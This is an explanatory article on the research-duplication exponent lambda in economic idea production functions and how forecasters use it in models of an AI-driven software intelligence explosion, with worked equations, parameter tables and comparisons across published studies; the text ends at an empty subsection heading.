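# The stepping-on-toes effect: duplicated research effort in models of an intelligence explosion

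## What lambda measures and where it came from

The stepping-on-toes effect is the loss of productivity when more people do research at the same time. As a field adds researchers, some repeat work that others are already doing, and some wait for results that can't be rushed, so progress speeds up by a smaller factor than headcount grows. Economists who study long-run growth measure this effect with a single exponent, usually written as lambda (λ), which determines how much faster a field would move if, for example, it got a thousand times more researchers overnight. AI forecasters have borrowed lambda because AI systems that can do AI research could multiply the number of researchers by more than any human field has seen.

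### The idea production function

Lambda belongs to the idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from the amount of research effort and the level of technology already reached:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which can mean the productivity of a whole economy or the efficiency of one kind of software. S is research effort, most simply the number of researchers at work at that moment, and θ (theta) is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent on S is λ. The exponent on A is −β, where β (beta) is the difficulty exponent. The larger β is, the more growth slows as technology advances. In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), the growth economist Charles Jones counts new ideas per year instead of percentage growth, so his equation has A^φ (phi) in place of A^(−β). The two equations are the same when φ equals 1 − β.

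At λ = 1 there is no duplication, and twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.5 a field needs four times the researchers to double its pace. The table gives the speed-up for larger increases in the number of researchers, with the level of technology held fixed.

| λ | 2 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 178 | about 32,000 |
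| 0.6 | 1.5 | 63 | about 4,000 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 16 | about 250 |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 4 | 16 |

The choice of lambda matters more as a field grows. The rows for 0.6 and 0.4 differ by about 15 percent when a field doubles in size, which would be hard to detect in the history of any real field. They differ by a factor of four at a thousandfold increase and by a factor of sixteen at a millionfold increase.

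### The prediction that failed

The leading growth models of the early 1990s, beginning with Paul Romer's in 1990, in effect set β to zero. A then drops out of the right-hand side, so the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers. Growth should therefore keep accelerating in an economy that keeps adding researchers. Jones (1995) argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts this "scale effects" prediction, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model.

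With β at zero and λ at 1, tripling the number of researchers should triple the growth rate. According to *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002), the share of American workers in research and development roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. Yet income per person grew only slightly faster, at 1.95 percent a year from 1950 to 1994, compared with 1.75 percent from 1870 to 1929.

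A lower λ would not have fixed the older models. At λ = 0.5 they still predict growth 1.7 times as fast, and any λ above zero gives endless acceleration for as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. A β above zero reconciles the equation with the historical record. Growth then stays constant if the gain from extra researchers exactly offsets the rising difficulty, that is, if λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. In the long run, technology therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. It follows, as Jones explains in the 2004 chapter, that moving a larger share of the population into research makes a country permanently richer but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

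Lambda entered this framework with less support than β. The 2004 chapter presents duplication as a plausible reason for λ to be below 1, something "one imagines", but does not measure it.

### Why duplication is an externality

In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) took the effect more seriously as an economic problem, asking whether a market economy does too much research or too little. Duplication is one reason it might do too much. It can be accidental, as when two researchers working independently find the same improvement in inkjet printing. It can also be deliberate, as when several firms in a patent race run parallel programs to develop a faster computer chip, each hoping to finish first.

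In both cases the newcomer imposes a loss on others, which economists call an externality. A firm that enters research expects to earn the average return, but its entry lowers the returns of all the others, so it adds only λ times that average to total discovery. At λ = 0.5, half of the newcomer's gain is other firms' loss. Jones and Williams calculate that if firms took this into account, the share of output going to research would fall by a fraction 1 − λ, or half in this example. This externality is the strongest force toward overinvestment in their model.

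They nevertheless conclude that the economy usually does too little research, because inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions and later researchers build on them for free. In a typical run of the model, the best level of research spending is 1.7 times the actual level at λ = 0.5 and 2.6 times at λ = 1. The market spends slightly too much only at λ = 0.25.

The model allows any λ above 0 and up to 1, and the published results run from 0.25 to 1. Jones and Williams also argue for a lower bound of about 0.5. They multiply a return to research of at least 30 percent by research spending of at least 2.2 percent of output, then divide by productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year, which gives 0.53. They mention an earlier estimate of about 0.2 by the economist Samuel Kortum but distrust it, partly because it rests on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the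 twentieth century. Their bound describes research spending across the whole American economy, including patent races. A single laboratory that runs all its researchers under one plan has no internal patent races, so its λ could well be higher.

Lambda would not have to be 1 even under perfect management. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model and finds that some duplication is worthwhile under uncertainty, because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds. If each of two independent teams has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent. The second team adds only 25 percentage points, compared with 50 for the first, but hiring it may still be the right decision.

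### How researchers get in each other's way

The effect is named for repeated work. A second identical factory doubles the output of robots, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing of value, since everybody can use one copy of an idea. Trammell (2026) traces the problem to this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, arguing that extra researchers help only to the extent that the work divides into different useful tasks.

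If researchers choose blindly among 1,000 worthwhile projects, a hundred researchers will cover about 95 different projects. A thousand will cover only about 632, because many will duplicate each other's work, and ten thousand will cover practically all of them. Going from a hundred researchers to a thousand therefore multiplies the useful work by 6.6, as if λ were about 0.8, while going from a thousand to ten thousand multiplies it by only 1.6, as if λ were 0.2. Real researchers talk to each other and choose better than this, and real fields open up new projects as they go, but the example shows that the loss from duplication depends on how crowded the field already is.

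Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell gives the example of a team trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double it in ten minutes. They have to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, and they will probably need several rounds before productivity rises. The same holds for AI research, where parts of a training run depend on earlier parts. More computers allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. If steps like these take up a tenth of a project's duration, adding people can't make the project more than ten times faster.

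Coordination also takes time away from research, because researchers have to learn from one another's results, divide up the promising directions and combine their work. The number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 45 among ten people to nearly half a million among a thousand. Better tools can reduce this burden. Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than humans, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and experiment logs directly, but he does not expect the burden to disappear.

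A growing human field may also have to hire less able people. This loss is separate from duplication, and the idea production function leaves it out because Jones assumes in the 2004 chapter that all labour is identical. But an estimate of λ based on comparing a field's headcount with its progress will include some of this loss if it occurs, and will then be too low for a workforce of equally capable AI systems.

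### Crowding, difficulty and thinking speed

It is easy to confuse λ and β because both make research look less productive as a field grows. λ measures the loss from crowding at one moment, while β measures the loss over time as researchers use up the easier ideas. Jones compares the loss over time to fishing in a pond with a limited number of fish, where each new one may be harder to catch. In that analogy, λ concerns how many people are fishing at once.

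λ and β affect growth at different times. Suppose a field doubles in size overnight and then stays at that size, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.27, one of the combinations that Jones and Williams use. The growth rate immediately rises to 1.41 times its old value, an increase that depends only on λ because technology has not yet advanced. As technology advances, β slows growth, which returns to its old rate when technology reaches 3.6 times its starting level.

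Past discoveries can still help researchers today when β is positive. The exponent φ measures the net effect of the help researchers get from earlier knowledge and the exhaustion of easy finds. If φ lies between 0 and 1, a researcher produces more new ideas than a predecessor did, but a smaller percentage improvement, because the stock of ideas has grown faster than each researcher's output. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports falling percentage returns across a range of industries, products and firms.

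A long record of steady growth is not enough to estimate the exponents λ and β separately. Jones and Williams calculated the β that would fit the same American history under four assumed values of λ. A λ of 0.25 required a β of 0.14, and a λ of 1 required a β of 0.54. The ratio λ/β was about 1.84 in all four cases. That ratio is enough to predict how growth behaves over decades, but not what a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers would do next month, which depends on λ alone.

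λ does not apply to increases in serial speed, meaning how fast each researcher thinks, because they add no new researchers who could duplicate work. If everyone in a laboratory and all the equipment ran 30 times faster, the same people would do the same steps in the same order, with the same amount of repeated work, and finish 30 times sooner.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers a case in which 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher, each thinks 30 times as fast, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed. The calculation adds a second exponent, the labour share α (alpha), which is the weight of cognitive labour relative to computing power in software progress. Forethought uses λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5. Having 30 times more researchers then speeds progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8 times. Thinking 30 times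 faster speeds it by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times, because limited computing power for experiments still reduces the gain but crowding does not. Together, the two changes speed progress by about 15 times. Treating the whole 900-fold increase in labour as extra researchers would give a speedup of 7.7 times, about half as much.

The result depends on the values 0.6 and 0.5, which are assumptions. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests a check that needs no exponents, which is to imagine a laboratory with fewer researchers and less time than today's but the same total computing power. A reader who expects this laboratory to make far less progress should also expect a large gain from many fast AI researchers. The check tests whether the reader's beliefs are consistent, and it treats headcount, time and computing power separately, as any use of λ must.

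### The same letters with other meanings

These papers use some of the same letters for different quantities, so it helps to check the definitions before taking a number from one paper into another model. Forethought uses α for labour's share in software research, Jones and Williams use it for labour's share in producing ordinary goods, and Jones's 2004 chapter uses it for the weight of capital goods. That chapter also uses β for a constant in an equation about education and, in its opening pages, λ for a number that multiplies all inputs to a factory. Forethought uses S for the level of software, which is A in the equation above, and R for research effort. The letter r is an interest rate in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, but in models of an intelligence explosion it usually stands for the returns to software research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

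## How to choose a value for lambda

Growth statistics alone can't determine λ, because research effort and technology have mostly grown together. Calculations by Jones and Williams showed that such data determine only the ratio λ/β. Economists call this an identification problem, because every λ has a matching β that fits the data equally well.

### What the American record leaves open

The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (revised version published in the American Economic Review, 2020). The paper divides American spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year, while productivity growth has slowed a little.

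The published article estimates β at 3.1 for 1930 to 2015, assuming λ is 1. The same data imply a β of about 2.3 if λ is 0.75 and about 1.6 if λ is 0.5.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al.) assumes a value for λ rather than estimating one, though forecasters sometimes cite it as a source. It sets λ to 1 in the main analysis and tries 3/4 in an appendix. The paper tests whether research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, is falling, and the answer hardly depends on λ. Across the whole economy, research productivity falls by 5.3 percent a year at λ = 1 and by 4.1 percent at λ = 3/4.

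They give several reasons for choosing a λ of 1. Less talented researchers earn less, so measuring effort by spending already gives them less weight, which removes one cause of diminishing returns. They also see no consensus on the right value and note that one economist has considered a λ above 1, because researchers may benefit from belonging to a larger network. Finally, they expect more duplication when research doubles within a year than when it grows over decades, so λ may be lower in the short run than in the long run. This last point matters a good deal for AI because automated researchers could arrive much faster than human researchers did in the American record.

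Even with λ fixed at 1, β depends on how one measures research effort. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues try two other ways of converting spending into researchers, and the economy-wide β falls to 2.5 or 2.6. This is most of the drop that lowering λ to 0.75 would cause.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 to examine how AI researchers would affect technology as a whole. They say they follow Bloom and colleagues in assuming λ = 3/4, but Bloom and colleagues used that value only as a robustness check. Their β is the value Bloom and colleagues obtain at that λ. It is slightly above 2.3 because productivity growth was not perfectly steady.

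They first calculate how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress, at recent rates, into ten years. Immediately making progress ten times faster takes a 21.5-fold jump in effort, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. Effort must then keep growing to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Effort normally grows by about 4 percent a year, so progress at ten times the pace requires growth of 40 percent a year, or another 29-fold increase over the decade. Multiplying the two increases gives a total of about 600-fold.

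In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, total research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after AI matches human researchers, for a total increase of about ten million times. They conclude that this would produce more than 300 years of progress. The equation counts only thinking as research effort. They accept that experiments, equipment and physical labour would slow progress, but still expect a century of progress in less than a decade.

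The table shows their calculation for other values of λ, with β adjusted to keep λ/β unchanged. The last column is calculated with continuous growth, which gives about 280 years for their own values, a little below their figure.

| λ | Matching β | Jump in effort needed to make progress 10 times faster at once | Years of progress in a decade if effort grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 times | 310 |
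| 0.75 | 2.4 | 22 times | 280 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 100 times | 220 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 316 times | 175 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 100,000 times | 60 |

The size of the initial jump depends heavily on λ, but progress over the decade depends on it much less. A lower λ comes with a lower β, so more effort is wasted at any moment, but the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly. The conclusion holds with a λ of 0.4 but not with 0.2. Lowering λ without lowering β removes this offset, and the model no longer fits the history it was based on.

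MacAskill and Moorhouse regard a λ of 3/4 as conservative for AI. They cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute around half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect to a fall in researchers' average ability as research expands. Adding copies of an AI system would not lower average ability, so λ would be closer to 1. But if the measure of effort already weights researchers by pay, raising λ would partly correct for the same decline twice, though Ekerdt and Wu argue that pay does not capture all of it.

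### Separating the two exponents

A sudden change in research effort could make it possible to estimate λ separately from β, because the immediate change in the pace of progress depends only on λ. Uneven growth in research effort can also help, provided that technology doesn't grow in the same pattern.

In the US data, research effort has varied little independently of technology. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.974 between its measures of the two. A correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size for estimating their exponents separately by 1 − ρ², so the 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations.

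They fitted the equation anyway, with an added term for random variation in progress. The best fit was a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51). They estimated the ratio λ/β much more precisely, at about 0.25 (standard error 0.06), but only after excluding negative values of λ. The data did not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity.

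Erdil and colleagues found a better test in computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues measured technology by how little computation the program needed to reach a given playing strength, and research effort by the number of tests completed per day. Between 2013 and 2024, these two series moved together much less closely than the American ones. They estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β at 0.48 (standard error 0.07).

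This is the most precise estimate of λ in their study, but it uses the number of tests, rather than the number of people, to measure research effort. The number of tests can rise because there are more developers, more ideas per developer or more machines to run the tests on. Developers may also run more tests when the program looks easy to improve. Testing and progress would then rise together even if the extra tests contributed little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. If developers worked hardest when progress stalled, the estimate would be too low. The usual remedy is to find an outside event that changed research effort without affecting progress in any other way, but Erdil and colleagues did not find a suitable one.

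For each of four other kinds of software, they had only one observation, the average rate of progress over a period of years. They measured effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject and combined the data with a very broad prior (a starting assumption about λ) that had a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.08 to 12.7. The table shows all six estimates. The ranges for the American economy and Stockfish are approximate and were calculated from the standard errors.

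| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of λ | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | spending divided by wages | 1.33 | 0 to 2.7 |
| Stockfish | tests per day | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| Computer vision | publishing authors | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | publishing authors | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | publishing authors | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 |
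| Linear programming | publishing authors | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 |

The four estimates of λ based on authors are all above 1, but they are not evidence that crowding helps software research, because a single observation mainly constrains the ratio λ/β and the prior strongly influences each exponent separately. The ranges are also wide enough to include almost any λ a forecaster might propose.

Older studies do not narrow the choice much. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of idea production in which the exponent that appears to correspond to λ ranges from 0.10 to 0.85. The studies that estimate a patent equation are near the bottom of that range, between 0.12 and 0.34. Patents are a doubtful measure here because a change in patent law can alter the count even when research has not changed.

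Some growth economists also explain the American record without assuming that research gets harder. In their models, a growing economy keeps adding products and the extra researchers spread out over them, so the number of researchers per product and the rate at which each product improves stay the same. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying narrow fields such as computer chips and individual crops, and mostly found falling research productivity there too. Their results do not fully rule out the explanation, since firms could keep introducing new products to replace those that have become hard to improve. If spreading explains part of the record, the whole economy's weak response to extra researchers would be a poor guide to how a laboratory would respond if it put all of its researchers on one product.

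### Choosing by judgment

Because the measurements are so imprecise, forecasters must rely largely on judgment. Davidson and Houlden, who chose the λ of 0.6 in Forethought's calculation, say that good evidence is lacking. In an online discussion of a takeoff model, one participant proposed a median of 0.4 and mentioned possible evidence for values as low as 0.2. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a λ of 0.4 makes 1,000 average OpenAI researchers equal to one average researcher working 16 times as fast. At 0.2, that one researcher would need to work only 4 times as fast.

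A good way to test a value of λ is to work out what it implies for a real laboratory. If λ is 0.4, going from 100 researchers to 1,000 has the same effect as making the original 100 work 2.5 times as fast. Whether a value is plausible depends on the laboratory's starting size. Greenblatt found 0.4 fairly reasonable for a laboratory that is already large, but implausible if it applies all the way down to a single researcher. Greenblatt's median for realistic expansions was about 0.55, which raises the multiplier from 2.5 to 3.5.

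Both intuitions can be right if λ falls as a team grows. Suppose λ is 0.8 as the team grows from one researcher to ten, 0.6 from ten to 100, and 0.4 from 100 to 1,000. The 1,000 researchers are then equivalent to one researcher working 63 times as fast, the same as with a constant λ of 0.6. But using 0.6 to predict the effect of the last tenfold expansion would give a speed-up of 4 times, when the true figure is 2.5.

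Greenblatt then suspected that the two sides were discussing different quantities. Greenblatt meant the disadvantage of having many researchers work in parallel rather than fewer work faster, while the proposed 0.4 may also have included the limits set by computing power. The exchange did not settle the question, but the difference has a large effect on forecasts. If cognitive labour has a weight α of 0.5, as Forethought assumes, a λ of 0.8 gives a combined exponent of 0.4. A forecaster who mistook that 0.4 for λ and multiplied it by α again would get 0.2, and would predict that a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up progress by 4 times instead of 16. The Stockfish estimate of 0.39 could be misread in the same way, because it is close to the proposed median but comes from tests that use computing power.

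A value of λ is safe to reuse only if you know the range of team sizes it covers and whether it already includes limits on computing power. For example, a value could be reported as "0.55 for growth from 100 to 1,000 researchers, with computing power counted separately." For a forecast about an existing laboratory, the most useful question to ask people who work there is how much faster they would progress with ten times as many equally able colleagues and enough computing power for all of them. An answer of 2.5 times implies a λ of 0.4, and 5 times implies 0.7.

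## How to put lambda into a model of automated AI research

The effect of λ on a forecast depends on where the exponent appears in the model and on what the modeller holds fixed when changing it. The same cut in λ can end an intelligence explosion or only slow it down.

### The 2023 takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. In the simulation, AI gradually takes over tasks in software and hardware research. This raises research effort, which speeds up progress and leads to more automation. A stepping-on-toes parameter reduces the gain from adding effort in parallel.

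Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an online playground where readers can change the model's inputs. The playground calls the exponent λ the "R&D parallelization penalty", which is confusing because a higher value means a smaller loss from parallelization.

The median result was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from λ, since the simulation also includes growing budgets, better chips and tasks that AI cannot yet do. The role of λ is easier to follow in two later models from Forethought, which are simpler because they start after AI has automated all AI research and hold computing hardware fixed.

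### The feedback loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson explain the loop with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. A software intelligence explosion is this kind of acceleration with hardware fixed.

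The example assumes that two systems write twice as many papers as one. At λ = 0.6 they would write only 1.5 times as many, so three papers would take almost two months and the acceleration would nearly disappear.

Davidson and Houlden put the loop into equations for the Forethought model that gave the 15-fold speed-up. With A as the level of software and S as research effort, the equations are:

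growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

S = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = d × A

L is cognitive labour, C is computing power for experiments and d is a constant. The third equation closes the loop, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. C never changes, so substituting the second and third equations into the first gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λα − β)

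The product λα is p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel cognitive labour doubles. Better software speeds up research through p and makes further improvements harder to find through β. The ratio of the two is r, the returns to software research:

r = λα / β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Each doubling of software then takes less time than the one before:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

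r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and p affects how sharply it does so.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing four inputs at random from the ranges below. Their middle values of p and r correspond to λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
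| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They also assume that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software. If r starts at 1.2, progress therefore accelerates for only the first sixth of those doublings and then slows down.

In about 60 percent of runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years did. A year of progress means the amount that hardware and software together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

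### Example 1: the first jump

In the 15-fold speed-up, λ reduces the gain from having 30 times as many researchers (30^0.3, or 2.8) but not the gain from having them think 30 times as fast (30^0.5, or 5.5).

The equations above instead apply λ to all of S, so they treat faster thinking as if it caused crowding too, and the speed-up is 30^0.3 × 30^0.3, or about 8. Davidson and Houlden use both versions in the same paper. The 15-fold version is better for this purpose because faster thinking adds no crowding. A modeller can use it by writing L as the number of researchers to the power λ, multiplied by their speed, and removing λ from S.

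The inconsistency does not affect their main results, because they draw the initial speed-up directly from the range of 2 to 32. They chose that range after looking at several kinds of evidence, including a survey of five AI researchers whose answers imply that software progress would become 10 or 28 times faster, depending on how the question was asked. They chose a deliberately cautious middle value of 8 because weaker AI systems may already have made some of the easier improvements by then.

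The difference between speed and numbers also matters after the first jump. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement is worth as much as doubling the number of parallel researchers. Doubling everyone's speed is worth more than that, equivalent to having 3.2 times as many researchers at λ = 0.6 and 5.7 times as many at λ = 0.4. Counting a doubling of speed as a single doubling of software therefore underestimates its effect.

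### Example 2: the pace after the jump

Eth and Davidson graphed software progress in the first year after full automation for several values of r. They ignored the stepping-on-toes effect, which amounts to setting p to 1. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the second takes 19 days, the third 12 days and the fourth 7.6 days. Each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, so if software could improve without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into 2.7 months.

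At p = 0.3, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the one before. The second takes 26 days and the third 23, and the whole series takes 7.7 months. This is still an explosion, but people have almost three times as long to notice and respond.

Duplication causes only part of the delay, because p also includes the limit set by computing power. With no duplication (λ = 1) and α at 0.5, p is 0.5 and the series takes 4.8 months. Lowering λ to 0.6 reduces p to 0.3 and adds the remaining 2.9 months.

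A low p also makes a slowdown more gradual. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, p = 1 gives five doublings in the first year, a 32-fold improvement, while p = 0.3 gives eight, a 256-fold improvement. Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, a lower p brings the path closer to steady exponential growth, as Eth and Davidson explain in a note to their graph. Like Trammell, they expect AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, which would weaken the stepping-on-toes effect.

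These comparisons hold the first doubling time fixed at one month. In a full forecast, a lower λ would also make the first jump smaller, so the first doubling would take longer.

### Example 3: whether progress accelerates at all

Suppose a forecaster starts from Davidson and Houlden's middle values but lowers λ from 0.6 to 0.4, which reduces p to 0.2. If β stays at 0.25, r falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and there is no explosion. If r stays at 1.2, β has to fall to 0.17, and the explosion still happens, but a little more slowly. The last column of the table shows how long software would take to improve about a thousandfold, starting with a doubling time of one month and ignoring limits on how far it can improve.

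| Assumption | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 3.4 percent shorter | 8.6 months |
| λ = 0.4, same β | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.5 percent longer | 11.7 months |
| λ = 0.4, same r | 0.17 | 1.2 | 2.3 percent shorter | 9.0 months |

Keeping r fixed fits the evidence better when the forecaster is simply unsure about λ. Data from a period of steady growth cannot separate λ from β, but they give an estimate of r, which is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. The β of 0.25 for AI software comes from assuming p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, not from measurement, so a forecaster who changes λ has to recalculate it.

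Davidson and Houlden use this argument to defend drawing p and r separately. They consider the objection that λα and β are more fundamental, so the model should draw those instead. They reply that the best available evidence is about r. If the evidence indicates that r is 2 and the model draws a high λα, then β must also be high to fit that evidence. They describe the choice as tentative.

The argument fails if λ changes when AI systems replace people, because the data on r come from human researchers. β describes how quickly the problem gets harder, which does not depend on who is working on it. If AI systems coordinate better and raise λ from 0.6 to 0.8, β should stay the same and r should rise from 1.2 to 1.6. If λ falls to 0.4 because there are far more AI researchers than there were humans, r should fall to 0.8. The forecaster should multiply the measured r by the ratio of the new λ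 to the old one. Only this ratio matters for whether progress accelerates, so a forecaster can leave the human λ uncertain and estimate how much better or worse AI systems would be than humans at working in parallel.

The starting value of r is uncertain too. Davidson and Houlden adjust an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision to reach 1.2, and several of the adjustments are guesses. They raise r to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, and to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because research gets harder as software approaches its limits.

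The first of these adjustments depends on λ because it converts gains in capability into an equivalent number of extra researchers. When λ is lower, extra researchers are less useful, so it takes more of them to match the same gain in capability. This is a reason to raise r slightly when lowering λ.

### The same cancellation when humans still do some of the work

λ also drops out of a model in which automation is never complete. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it has already learned. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. Without enough progress in capability, the tasks left to humans hold everything back, and without enough progress in efficiency,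 a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

The returns on the efficiency side are λη/β, where η (eta) is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of technology rises by 1 percent. That level has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or β on its own. But when growth is steady, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology, and λ/β is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. Since η is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of technology, multiplying the two removes technology from the calculation:

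efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli puts the two rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, measured as changes in the natural logarithm, which gives returns of 1.07. The same calculation gives returns of 3.45 for capability. Both returns have to be above 1.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws from the six uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. λ was not among the inputs. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most, and knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

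This calculation also assumes that λ will be the same for AI researchers as for the humans in the data. The efficiency returns are so close to 1 that a slightly lower λ for AI researchers would reverse the result. If the human λ is 0.6, an AI λ below about 0.56 would push the returns under 1. No existing measurement of λ is precise enough to detect such a difference.

### Keeping duplication apart from a shortage of computing power

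Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even if researchers never duplicated any work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this limit separately from duplication. They first combine labour and computing power into research effort, then raise the result to the power λ. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well labour can replace computing power.

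The table gives their conditions for an explosion, rewritten with β and α. The last two columns use α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

| Labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to substitute (σ above 1) | λ greater than β | yes | yes |
| In between (σ = 1) | λα greater than β | yes | no |
| Hard to substitute (σ below 1) | β below 0 | no | no |

Davidson and Houlden assume the middle case. If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, research effort reaches a limit no matter how many AI researchers there are, and no value of λ can produce an explosion. Progress would accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

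One attempt to estimate σ used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It measured how computing power per employee changed as staff became more expensive relative to chips. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that computing power and labour are easy to substitute for each other. A second version assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so the experiments become more expensive as the models grow. The estimate dropped to −0.10, in effect zero, which means that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

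Both estimates rest on only 27 observations and the assumption that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. The choice of estimate affects the forecast more than varying λ between 0.4 and 0.6 does.

A forecaster can also use this distinction to tell λ from p and avoid counting the shortage of computing power twice. If a laboratory doubles both its researchers and its computing power for experiments, and progress becomes 52 percent faster, the exponent is 0.6, which is λ. If it doubles only its researchers and progress becomes 23 percent faster, the exponent is 0.3, which is p. Because p already includes the effect of the shortage, the forecaster should not multiply it by α again.

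Measurements of r can be too high for a world with fixed hardware, because they come from years when computing power was growing. If computing power for experiments grew as fast as the number of researchers, the measured value is λ/β and has to be multiplied by α to correct for this. At α = 0.5, that would halve it. Davidson and Houlden cut their value by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, partly because the largest experiments grew along with the available computing power, so laboratories could not run more of them. If they had halved it, their remaining adjustments would have brought r to about 0.8 instead of 1.2.

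## How to check whether one exponent can cover millions of AI researchers

A constant λ above zero implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the engineers in the earlier robot-factory example need a year to double the factory's productivity. Under the idea production function, 74 million times as many engineers could double it in ten minutes, which is 52,560 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible because some of the work has to happen in sequence. An exponent that fits a laboratory's growth from 100 researchers to 1,000 may therefore fail at a millionfold increase.

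### A ceiling on useful research effort

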